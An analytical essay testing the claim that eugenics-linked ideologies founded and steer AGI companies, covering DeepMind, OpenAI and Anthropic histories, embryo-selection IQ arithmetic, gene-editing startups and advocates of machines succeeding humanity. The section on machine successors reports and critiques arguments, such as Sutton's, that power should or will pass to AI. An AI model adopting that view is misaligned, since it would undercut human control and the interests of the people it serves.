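- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

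Claude's conversion of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem makes the last of these look likely well before 2029, though converting one proof doesn't show that a system can convert them all. The kitchen task still looks hard. Musk never took the bet, which is a pity, because few people on either side have stated so clearly what would prove them wrong.

These examples are famous, so they can't show how often either side is right. They do suggest that enthusiasts' mistakes are mostly about dates, especially for replacing whole jobs, and that sceptics' mistakes are mostly about what the method can't do. Chan and his co-authors have now given 2028 as the date for fully automated AI research, and Altman has given March 2028 for an automated researcher at OpenAI.

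## Whether these ideologies started and steered the AGI companies

The eugenics charge needs a causal claim, namely that the older ideas affected what the people building AGI did. Torres writes in an encyclopedia entry that the AGI race "emerged out of" the TESCREAL movement. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the 2024 paper as saying that the ideologies "drive the AGI race". These statements could mean any of three things:

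- *Founding.* People who held these beliefs started the first AGI companies or paid for them.
- *Steering.* The beliefs still affect what the companies do.
- *Necessity.* Without the beliefs, nobody would be racing to build AGI.

One of these claims can be true without the others. If a hiker drops a match in a dry forest, the match causes the fire even if lightning would have started one a week later. The wind then determines where the fire spreads, whatever the hiker wanted.

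### Who founded the companies

DeepMind's founding supports Gebru and Torres's argument. Its co-founder Shane Legg was working as a software engineer when he read a book by Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian, and came to think there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. TIME reports that he took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university in 2003 to study AI. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Hassabis's friend Mustafa Suleyman.

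They needed investors at a time when most AI researchers thought Legg's forecast was crazy. Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, describes how they found one. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for believers, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, who invested. Jaan Tallinn, who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, was another early investor.

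Of DeepMind's three founders, only Legg came from transhumanist circles, though his contacts led to the funding. Hassabis had designed computer games and studied neuroscience, and he wanted to understand nature. Mallaby writes that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd", in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Book review*. Suleyman talked to nurses and found that what they really needed was better pagers. Even Thiel may not have invested out of faith. He liked the company partly because it was unfashionable, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found it too expensive and too mainstream.

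OpenAI began as an attempt to beat Google. In an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory to build "the first general AI", governed by five people: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Altman, Musk and Moskovitz are on Gebru and Torres's list of billionaires with links to the movements or their vision of the future.

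Musk gave a more personal reason in April 2026, when he told a court that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a founder of Google, called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*), so he had a motive to present himself as a high-minded founder. A jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But he had expressed the same fear in emails from 2015, long before any lawsuit. That November he wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief".

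The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes trial evidence that Musk and Altman wanted to build AI more safely than profit-driven companies such as Google and Facebook would. Much of their fear of AI came from the circles Gebru and Torres describe. Both men had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), the longtermist Nick Bostrom's book about how a superintelligent machine might escape control. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wants AGI research to stop, but Mallaby's account supports the claim about DeepMind.

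Effective altruists gave OpenAI money only after it had started. In March 2017, when OpenAI was 15 months old, Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, said it mainly wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. By OpenAI's account, reported in Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and its other donors together gave over $90 million, so the grant was roughly 22% of all its donations (30/135).

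Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the most famous effective altruist in business, led the second, of $580 million, in 2022. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, now works there. She has said that she doesn't identify as an effective altruist, and founders don't necessarily share their investors' beliefs, but the movement still played a large part in Anthropic's first two years.

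The claim that these ideologies started the AGI companies is therefore largely right. DeepMind's first big investor and most of Anthropic's early money came from these movements, as did much of the fear behind OpenAI. It is less clear how much the beliefs mattered to each person. Thiel's and Tallinn's notes on why they invested would help settle this, as would the messages in which Anthropic's founders discussed leaving OpenAI.

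### Who steers them now

Ideological belief and the pursuit of profit often lead to the same decisions. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that longtermism lets investors present an extreme gamble as a moral duty. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI based on hundreds of interviews, Karen Hao similarly argues that the company's grand mission helped it attract talent and capital. She describes one faction that expected AGI to bring utopia and another that feared it would destroy us. When a company raises money to build a bigger model, we can't tell which motive was decisive. Decisions where the two motives conflicted are more useful evidence.

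In 2017 OpenAI had to decide whether to remain purely a nonprofit. According to its own timeline, it realised early that year that it would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Musk's associate Shivon Zilis wrote in an email that Altman had said Karnofsky was "irked" by the move towards a for-profit company and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 anyway, and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

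Microsoft had its own reasons for investing. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an internal email that June that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in training large models. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Its unredacted parts are about catching up with a competitor rather than humanity's future. Commercial rivalry was therefore already driving investment in AI three years before ChatGPT.

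In Mallaby's account, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a product similar to ChatGPT. OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success made it harder for other companies to stay cautious. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime". Anthropic had in fact built a chatbot but was holding it back, partly because it didn't want to set off a race. A company interested only in profit would probably have taken the chance to be first.

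A year later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Two of its six members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, but Hao traces the dismissal largely to senior colleagues' complaints about Altman's honesty. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley then left the board, and effective altruists lost any control they may have had over OpenAI.

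DeepMind's founders also lost control. They ran short of money in 2013, and Musk, who held a small stake, bragged about it to Page, which drew Google's attention to DeepMind. Musk later feared Google would misuse the company. Hassabis rejected a higher offer from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google, which could supply enough computing power, and bargained for an oversight committee. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, attended a committee meeting at SpaceX and then backed OpenAI. The committee no longer exists, and Google has completely absorbed DeepMind, according to Millicosm's review.

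A shared belief doesn't guarantee that funders will go on agreeing either. Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky for years. In a lecture in September 2025, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", as Gizmodo reports. (Greta is the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.)

The case for steering is strongest at Anthropic. The company held back its first chatbot, and it gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the power to elect directors. One of the first five trustees, Zach Robinson, went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism. At OpenAI and Google, money and competition seem to have decided most of the important disputes. But the beliefs still have a less visible effect on who applies for jobs there and what staff think they are building. Legg told TIME that he used to raise AGI with job applicants to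 see how they reacted, and about a quarter of DeepMind's employees had joined the AGI community he started.

The private emails also count against the idea that AGI was only ever a slogan, because the people writing them had no public to impress. While negotiating over shares in September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they wanted to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. The AI Now Institute's account is consistent with this. It says that companies like OpenAI first used the term as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence and only later made it central to their marketing. Minutes of the meetings where OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT, or Anthropic decided to wait, would show which arguments changed anyone's mind much better than public statements do.

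### Whether the race needed them

People wanted to build a machine with general intelligence before any of the seven movements existed. In 1955, two years before Julian Huxley's essay on transhumanism, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", and listed self-improving machines among the topics to study. Their proposal described a scientific problem and included no theory about a higher kind of human.

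Dartmouth does have an indirect link to eugenics through Shannon, who did part of the work for his 1940 doctoral thesis, on the mathematics of genetics, at the Eugenics Record Office in New York State. But he soon left genetics for telephone circuits and codes, and nothing in the Dartmouth proposal depends on the thesis.

The Dartmouth workshop weakens the claim that these ideologies were necessary for the race to build AGI, but does not refute it. Scientists' early interest in building such machines does not explain why companies later raced to build them. Governments had lost interest in general machine intelligence by the 1970s, and in 2010 hardly anyone would fund it. A defender of Gebru and Torres can argue that AGI would have remained a scientific aspiration if nobody had believed in it strongly enough to risk a fortune.

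However, the crucial inventions came mostly from people outside these circles. Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that led the industry to take neural networks seriously. When Bostrom later asked Hinton why he did the research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In 2017 researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models. They tested it on translation, which Google would have wanted to improve even if these ideologies had never existed.

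The believers added a willingness to spend before anyone could see a market. In July 2017, five years before ChatGPT, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would need to increase its hardware spending exponentially each year, but that AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in all. An ordinary company would have struggled to justify such a plan to its shareholders. Google had experimental chatbots before ChatGPT but was slow to offer them to the public, and had to rush out a rival afterwards.

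Zuckerberg's change of mind shows that by 2024 people needed little belief to join the race for AGI. In 2014, Hassabis had judged him unable to see the importance of AI. In January 2024, when ChatGPT was already one of the fastest-growing products in history, Zuckerberg announced that Meta was working towards general intelligence too. He could have joined for commercial reasons alone, but he joined too late for his decision to be evidence about who would have started the race.

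Chinese developers are a better test, because most have weaker ties to these movements. Two of their leaders have explained their pursuit of AGI without a theory about posthumans. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money from a hedge fund called High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023 to pursue AGI. He told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that the motive was curiosity, and that the fund had collected about 10,000 advanced chips before ChatGPT came out. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main goal in AI, and justified the goal by the enormous size of the industry AGI would create.

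The ties are weaker in China, but some exist. Hugo de Garis, who calls people who want to build godlike machines "cosmists", ran an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in the late 2000s. Ben Goertzel helped him hold a summer school on AGI there in 2009. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have grown out of either the project or the summer school.

A more serious problem is that China's pursuit of AGI was not independent of earlier American work. In 2020, before High-Flyer bought most of its chips, OpenAI published its work on GPT-3, which showed what a very large language model could do. DeepSeek's first general language model closely followed the design of Meta's Llama. The Chinese companies are therefore evidence that people can pursue AGI without these ideologies once somebody else has made it look possible, but not that anyone would have done so without that earlier work.

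Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. LessWrong's reviewer isn't convinced, and thinks Altman and Musk started it for reasons that had little to do with competition from China. Altman seems to have thought that individuals mattered a great deal. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a 2023 text in which Altman told Musk that OpenAI would not have happened without him. A friendly message to an angry former donor is weak evidence, but Musk did supply up to a third of the nonprofit's donations and lent his name to its recruiting.

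The necessity claim is probably false in its strict form. The aim was old, the inventions were spreading and the commercial rewards were large, so someone would very likely have tried to build AGI eventually. But the believers probably brought the race forward by several years, which matters if governments and researchers would have used those years to prepare. No one can test this directly, but planning documents from Google and the Chinese search company Baidu between 2012 and 2017 would help, since they might show whether either company intended to build much larger language models before OpenAI did. High-Flyer's reasons for buying its chips would also help.

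### From transhumanism back to eugenics

All this evidence is about transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists. To show that eugenics influenced the AGI companies, Gebru and Torres also need to show that Huxley passed something distinctively eugenic on to the Extropians, that they passed it on to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and that those two passed it on to the companies' founders. This needs evidence because people can adopt one idea from a movement without adopting all its beliefs.

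We know some of what the founders took from these movements. Legg took his date for AGI from Kurzweil, who based it on the falling price of computing power. Altman and Musk took from Bostrom the warning that a superintelligent machine could escape control. DeepMind got an introduction from Yudkowsky and some capital from Thiel, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a board member who worried about safety. None of this requires believing that some people are better than others or caring who has children.

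The trial exhibits that Field describes are consistent with this. They contain many arguments about Google, computing power, shares and who would be in charge, but heredity and improving the human stock don't come up. In November 2015 Musk worried about naming the laboratory after the Turing test because that "sounds too much like we are replacing humans". This is only weak evidence, since he was discussing how a name would sound, and people seldom set out their whole philosophy in emails about funding.

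The idea these people are most likely to have inherited from eugenics is that intelligence is highly valuable. DeepMind's founders planned to "solve" intelligence and use it to solve everything else, and the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score that gave points only for a high IQ. Eugenicists also thought that intelligence was what society most needed. But the Dartmouth group in effect thought so too, as do many teachers and employers. Wanting more intelligence in the world is also different from wanting a world without people who have less of it.

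Better evidence would be a founder or major funder who wanted AGI in order to produce a superior kind of being and made decisions for that reason. Among the people in these records, Page comes closest, by Musk's account. But by the same account, Musk helped found OpenAI because what Page said appalled him.

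## Whether advocates of AGI favour selecting or replacing people

Someone can want AGI without caring which embryos parents choose or whether machines outlast us. But several prominent people in and around the AGI movement have written in favour of choosing children for their intelligence, or of letting machines succeed humanity. Some have also invested in companies that test or edit embryos.

### Bostrom on race and heredity

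Nick Bostrom sent his 1996 email during a discussion on the Extropians' mailing list about offensive ways of speaking. He wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites", adding that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, according to Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*. He wrote that most people would hear it as hatred of Black people, and used a racial slur to illustrate this.

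In January 2023 Bostrom heard that someone was searching the list's archives, so he published *Apology for an Old Email*. He called the email disgusting and wrote that it did not represent his views "then or now". He attributed some differences in mental ability to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care. He said the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and left it to others.

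It is hard to tell from this whether he still believes the claim. He said in 1996 that he did, so "then or now" makes sense only if he was rejecting the contempt in the email, or if he had been posing when he wrote it. He could have cleared this up by saying that the claim was false or that he had no good evidence for it.

Effective altruists disagreed about the apology. *Linkpost*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that Bostrom might still hold such views to some degree and was mainly trying to limit the damage. In *A Personal Response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a Black Nigerian living in Britain thought slightly better of Bostrom for not pretending to hold more acceptable opinions. Oxford investigated, and in August 2023 told Bostrom that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it thought his apology sincere. Bostrom quotes these findings on his website,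 in an excerpt that doesn't give Oxford's reasons.

His interest in heredity is easier to document from his published work. In the 2002 paper that raised the fear of "dysgenic pressures", he also pointed out that IQ scores had risen sharply over the past century. He expected genetic engineering to make the problem irrelevant by letting parents choose their children's genes. He didn't propose stopping anyone from having children.

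In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord published the reversal test, an argument for raising human intelligence. Most people would object to making everyone slightly less intelligent. Anyone who also objects to making everyone slightly more intelligent seems to think the present level is about ideal, and Bostrom and Ord ask why it should be. This is a good challenge to people who dislike any change, but it doesn't answer someone who objects to the method, such as choosing which embryos become people.

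Bostrom asked himself in the apology whether he supported eugenics and answered no, "not as the term is commonly understood". He favours giving parents wide choice over treatments for disease and some enhancements. That is a fair summary of liberal eugenics, although he doesn't use the name.

### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

In 2014 Bostrom and Carl Shulman estimated how much parents could raise a child's IQ by choosing among embryos. Shulman did the work as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI organisation, as MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) records. Bostrom used the same estimates that year in *Superintelligence*, the book Altman and Musk recommended. There he treated smarter humans as a slower route to superintelligence than AI.

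In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. If the parents pick the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over picking one at random is

gain = E(n) × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs, a measure of how widely they are spread. E(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. For ten draws it is 1.54. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, reports that Shulman and Bostrom set s at 7.5 points, half the standard deviation in the general population:

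1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points

Adding more embryos helps less and less. The best of 100 would gain about 19 points and the best of 1,000 about 24.

But s is 7.5 only if the score captures nearly all the genetic differences that matter. If it explains a share R² of the differences in IQ between people, then

s = 15 × √(R² / 2)

The 2 is there because siblings have only half as much genetic variance among them as the whole population does. For s to equal 7.5, the score would have to explain half the variance in IQ, and no existing score comes close.

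In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested a real genetic score that explained 4.3% of the differences in IQ. For that score, the formula gives a gain of 3.4 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos and 2.6 from choosing among five, a more typical number for one round of IVF. When the researchers simulated embryos from the DNA of real people, they found gains of about 3 and 2.5 points.

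Better scores would help, but common genetic variants can predict only so much. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated in the 2010s that they could explain at least 33% of the differences in intelligence. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the ceiling at 14%, based on a later study of siblings. Siblings are the right comparison because, like embryos of the same parents, they share a family's money and schooling. A score that works between families may partly reflect differences in those.

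| Share of IQ differences explained | Expected gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom's assumption) | 11.5 points |
| 33% (Gwern's estimate) | about 9 points |
| 14% (ceiling from siblings) | about 6 points |
| 4.3% (score tested in 2019) | about 3 points |

The newest commercial scores may already be near the lower ceiling. One explains about 13% of the differences between siblings on a short reasoning test, which would mean a gain of about 6 points, or perhaps 7 after allowing for the test's imprecision. The company selling it has kept the method secret, so nobody else can fully check the result.

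Parents can't count on the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered a case with ten embryos, average parents and a genetic score that explained 15% of the differences in IQ. The child's expected IQ was 106, but 95% of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four would be below average. They also examined 28 large families with adult children. In most of them, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

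Shulman and Bostrom themselves expected the effects of ordinary embryo selection over 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)", as they put it in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They expected much larger changes from a technique that doesn't yet exist for people:

- Choose the embryos with the best scores.
- Take stem cells from them and grow these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
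- Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
- Repeat.

Five rounds, each gaining 11.5 points, would add almost 58 points in under three years, before anyone was born. Real gains would probably shrink as the useful variation ran out. Shulman and Bostrom also warned of inbreeding, and of children being less closely related to the parents who raised them. The method could change a population far more than IVF can, and it more closely resembles a breeding programme.

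### Preventing disease and choosing intelligence

Sam Altman is the AGI leader with the clearest financial link to embryo editing. He and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, backed Preventive, a San Francisco company that the scientist Lucas Harrington founded in 2025. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, also backed it. According to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, Preventive has raised almost $30 million. Mulherin says he led the couple's investment (Particle.news' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive*).

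Preventive wants to edit an embryo's genes rather than choose between embryos. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that the company was working towards the birth of a child from an edited embryo. According to the excerpt in AllSides' *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (2025), executives had privately said that a couple with a genetic disease was interested. Harrington says the company is studying whether editing can safely correct "devastating genetic conditions".

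The Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley's race to produce genetically engineered humans* describes the investments as part of a push for designer babies. It repeats a report that Armstrong had floated a plan to work in secret and then reveal a healthy edited baby. His spokeswoman said that the idea was someone else's and that he had mentioned it only to reject it. This evidence shows that Altman and his husband helped to pay for research with a medical aim, but not that Altman wants to select for intelligence.

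Few families need embryo editing to avoid a disease, which gives critics a better reason for suspicion. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene, about a quarter of their embryos will inherit two, and a clinic can choose another embryo. Editing is necessary only when every embryo would be affected, for example because both parents have two faulty copies. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 19 genetic disorders, that fewer than a dozen American births a year fit that description. The number may be higher elsewhere. Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, may have thousands of couples whose children would all inherit sickle cell disease.

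At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement" (descendants inherit germline changes). He said that 99% of people, at least in that room, wanted a smarter baby or something similar. But Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, has suggested a wider medical market. An older woman may produce only two or three embryos, and repairing one could spare her many more rounds of IVF. Amato doesn't endorse enhancement, though she can imagine others arguing for it once editing is safe.

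The meeting took place at Lighthaven, a centre that is home to the rationalist community. About 100 people attended, and several of them told Undark that a blogger known for writing about race and intelligence was there. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose Berkeley Genomics Project organised the meeting, has ties to the rationalists and thinks AI will probably "completely destroy the world". He hopes genetic engineering will make the next generation intelligent enough to prevent this.

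This is strong evidence for Gebru and Torres's claim that an interest in breeding for intelligence survives in the movements they describe, but poor evidence that the same interest drives people to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen wants smarter people because he is afraid of AGI, so in his case the two projects compete.

Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, went furthest in promising to edit genes for intelligence. On its website, the company asked "why should only the smart have access to smart genes?" It ceased operations in late 2025, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Manhattan Genomics, a New York rival, also closed, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics, which focuses on genes that cause disease (Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

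None of these companies can legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States, because Congress stops the regulator from considering such trials. The science isn't ready either, because editing can change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo.

Choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence is legal in the United States, and companies already sell the service. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* reports that one company has offered to rank embryos by predicted schooling, household income and cognitive ability. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund has invested in Nucleus Genomics, which began offering IQ predictions for embryos in 2025. Thiel was also DeepMind's first big investor, so at least one early funder of AGI has helped fund selection for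 intelligence.

The line between disease and enhancement is less clear for conditions that many genes influence. *Science fictions* gives a simulated example in which parents choose, from ten embryos, the one with the lowest predicted body mass index. The average index falls by only about one point, but the number of people above 40, the example's cut-off for obesity, falls by nearly 45%. Many of those no longer above the cut-off have moved only just below it and are hardly any healthier. With cancer, which a person either has or doesn't, a similarly small shift could do real good. A company that advertises a large fall in risk may therefore be offering a large benefit or almost none, depending on the disease.

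### Is it eugenics if parents choose?

Eugenics usually means a programme to improve a population, so a couple who want to spare their child Tay-Sachs disease aren't practising it in that sense. Shulman and Bostrom come closer, because they begin their paper with the value of "human capital" to the economy and science. Benson-Tilsen also wants smarter children partly for what they could do for everyone else. All three would leave the choice to parents, but they share the old eugenics movement's interest in what kind of people society produces.

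Nicholas Agar, the philosopher who did the most to make liberal eugenics respectable, defends selection as a choice parents should be free to make. He argues that since parents may send a child to a good school or give her music lessons, they should also be free to seek a similar advantage through her genes. The argument works better for editing than for selection. Music lessons improve a particular child's prospects, but choosing one embryo over another changes which child is born without improving any child's prospects.

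Agar supports parental choice, but in *Humanity's End* (2010) he argued against radical enhancement, because people with vastly greater powers might no longer value the things that make human lives worth living. Supporting parental choice therefore doesn't require accepting the posthuman future that Gebru and Torres associate with it.

Julian Savulescu, who co-edited a book on human enhancement with Bostrom, goes further than Agar. In 2001 he argued that parents who can choose between possible children have a moral duty to pick the one they expect to have the best life. He argued that this duty includes selecting for intelligence, because intelligence helps with almost any plan a person might have, and that it applies even if selection makes society less equal. He would allow doctors to persuade parents but not to force them.

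This duty is troubling because how well a life goes depends on how other people behave. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University, quoted by Undark, imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and can change the colour of a future child's skin. Making the change might seem both abhorrent and responsible. Savulescu can say that society ought to end the discrimination instead, but the parent has to decide now, and a child with lighter skin might well have an easier life.

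Disability-rights critics object to selection against disabilities as well as selection for intelligence. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that parents who reject a possible child because of a disability let a single trait stand for the whole person. She thought they often did so with little idea of what disabled people's lives were like, and that much of the hardship disabled people faced came from how society treated them. She wanted parents to have better information and to think harder about what they were rejecting, but she didn't want to ban testing.

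A common reply is that preventing a disability needn't insult people who have it. Few people think pregnant women demean those with spina bifida by taking folic acid to prevent it. But folic acid protects a child the woman expects to have anyway, whereas selection decides which child she will have. Asch's objection is strongest for conditions such as deafness, which many people regard as compatible with an excellent life, and weakest for Tay-Sachs, which usually kills children before they are five.

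Whether selection today repeats the wrong of the old eugenics depends on what that wrong was, and the main accounts differ. If it was state coercion, selection by willing parents avoids it, although social pressure like that in Hurlbut's example could leave them less choice than the law allows. If it was false science, today's genetics is far better than Galton's, and the main danger is that companies will let parents who pay for a gain of three points believe they will get twelve.

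If eugenics was wrong because it ranked human worth, whether selecting for intelligence repeats that wrong depends on why parents do it. Parents who pick the highest IQ score because they think it will make their child's life easier may be mistaken, but they aren't saying that less intelligent people matter less. Someone who wants society to have fewer less intelligent people is much closer to saying that. Selecting for intelligence is therefore more open to the charge of eugenics than preventing a fatal disease, and a campaign for it is more open to the charge than one couple's choice.

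### Machines as successors

Torres argues that the old eugenicists wanted to improve the human species, but some advocates of AGI have taken eugenic thinking a step further and would let a superior kind of being replace it. Torres calls this view pro-extinctionism.

Some advocates of AGI favour replacing people, or hold a view close to that. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name and expected them to succeed us. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that we should prepare for succession rather than resist it, and asked, "Why would we want greater beings kept subservient?"

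Sutton gave his reasons more fully in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel:

- Humanity has no single government or shared view that could decide how AI develops.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI or to technologically augmented people, but he doesn't call for anyone's death. He thinks we can choose to see such beings as our offspring and take pride in them, and he hopes they will have good values.

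The last step of his argument is doubtful, because intelligence and power are only loosely connected even among people. Mathematicians, for example, seldom run countries. Even if all four steps were right, they would show only that succession will happen, not that we should welcome it.

Daniel Faggella, a writer and event organiser, popularised the phrase "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself". It must also be conscious and able to keep discovering new things of value. He thinks a reckless race to build AGI would probably produce an unworthy successor.

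Larry Page of Google may be the most powerful person to have favoured succession. Elon Musk told a court that Page had called him a "specieist". The physicist Max Tegmark also recalled, in *Life 3.0* (2017), hearing Page tell Musk at a party that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The founders of effective accelerationism wrote in 2022 that their movement had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

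Altman has proposed something in between. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he predicted that we would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". He thought humans would either fade away after creating digital intelligence or merge with it, and he preferred the merger.

Calling any of this eugenics stretches the word, since machines don't inherit human genes and nobody is deciding which people may have children. But someone can still believe that worth depends on intelligence when comparing people with machines. With the phrase "greater beings", Sutton ranks us below machines for roughly the same reason Galton ranked some people below others.

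Another argument for machine successors doesn't depend on ranking anyone by intelligence. If a machine were conscious and could be happy or suffer, its welfare might count as much as ours, just as an animal's pain counts regardless of its intelligence. This seems to be the point of calling someone a "specieist". This argument is a good reason to treat conscious machines well, but it doesn't follow that they should take our place, just as accepting that other people's children matter as much as our own doesn't mean we should give them our children's home.

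Replacing humanity is more coercive than selecting embryos. Parents who use Nucleus choose for their own family, but anyone who builds a successor to humanity chooses for eight billion people, almost none of whom have heard of the proposal. The science is also less certain, because nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. Faggella's worthy successor might have no experiences, and replacing people with it would then leave nobody to enjoy the universe.

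Many AI researchers reject replacement. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Some people building advanced AI, including Musk, also reject replacement. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft calls his goal "humanist superintelligence" and says it must stay under human control and serve people.

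Torres's answer to some of them is that Bostrom's 2002 paper defined an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", rather than to human beings. Human extinction might not count as a catastrophe by this definition if we left flourishing posthumans or machines behind. Someone can therefore campaign against human extinction by a hostile AI and still be content for our species to end in some other way. This is a fair point about Bostrom and those who use his definition. It doesn't apply to Russell, whose proposal gives machines no purpose apart from ours, or to people who simply want themselves and their families to go on living.

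### How common these views are

In surveys, people support preventing disease much more than choosing intelligence. Undark reports that in a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But majorities in 16 of those countries also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so the answers depend heavily on the question.

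Willingness to select for something like intelligence is evidently not limited to people who want AGI. *Iterated embryo selection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in older surveys between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. The figure was higher in a 2023 study in *Science* by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, where 38% of Americans said they would probably use embryo screening to improve a child's chance of attending a top college if they were already having IVF and the test was free.

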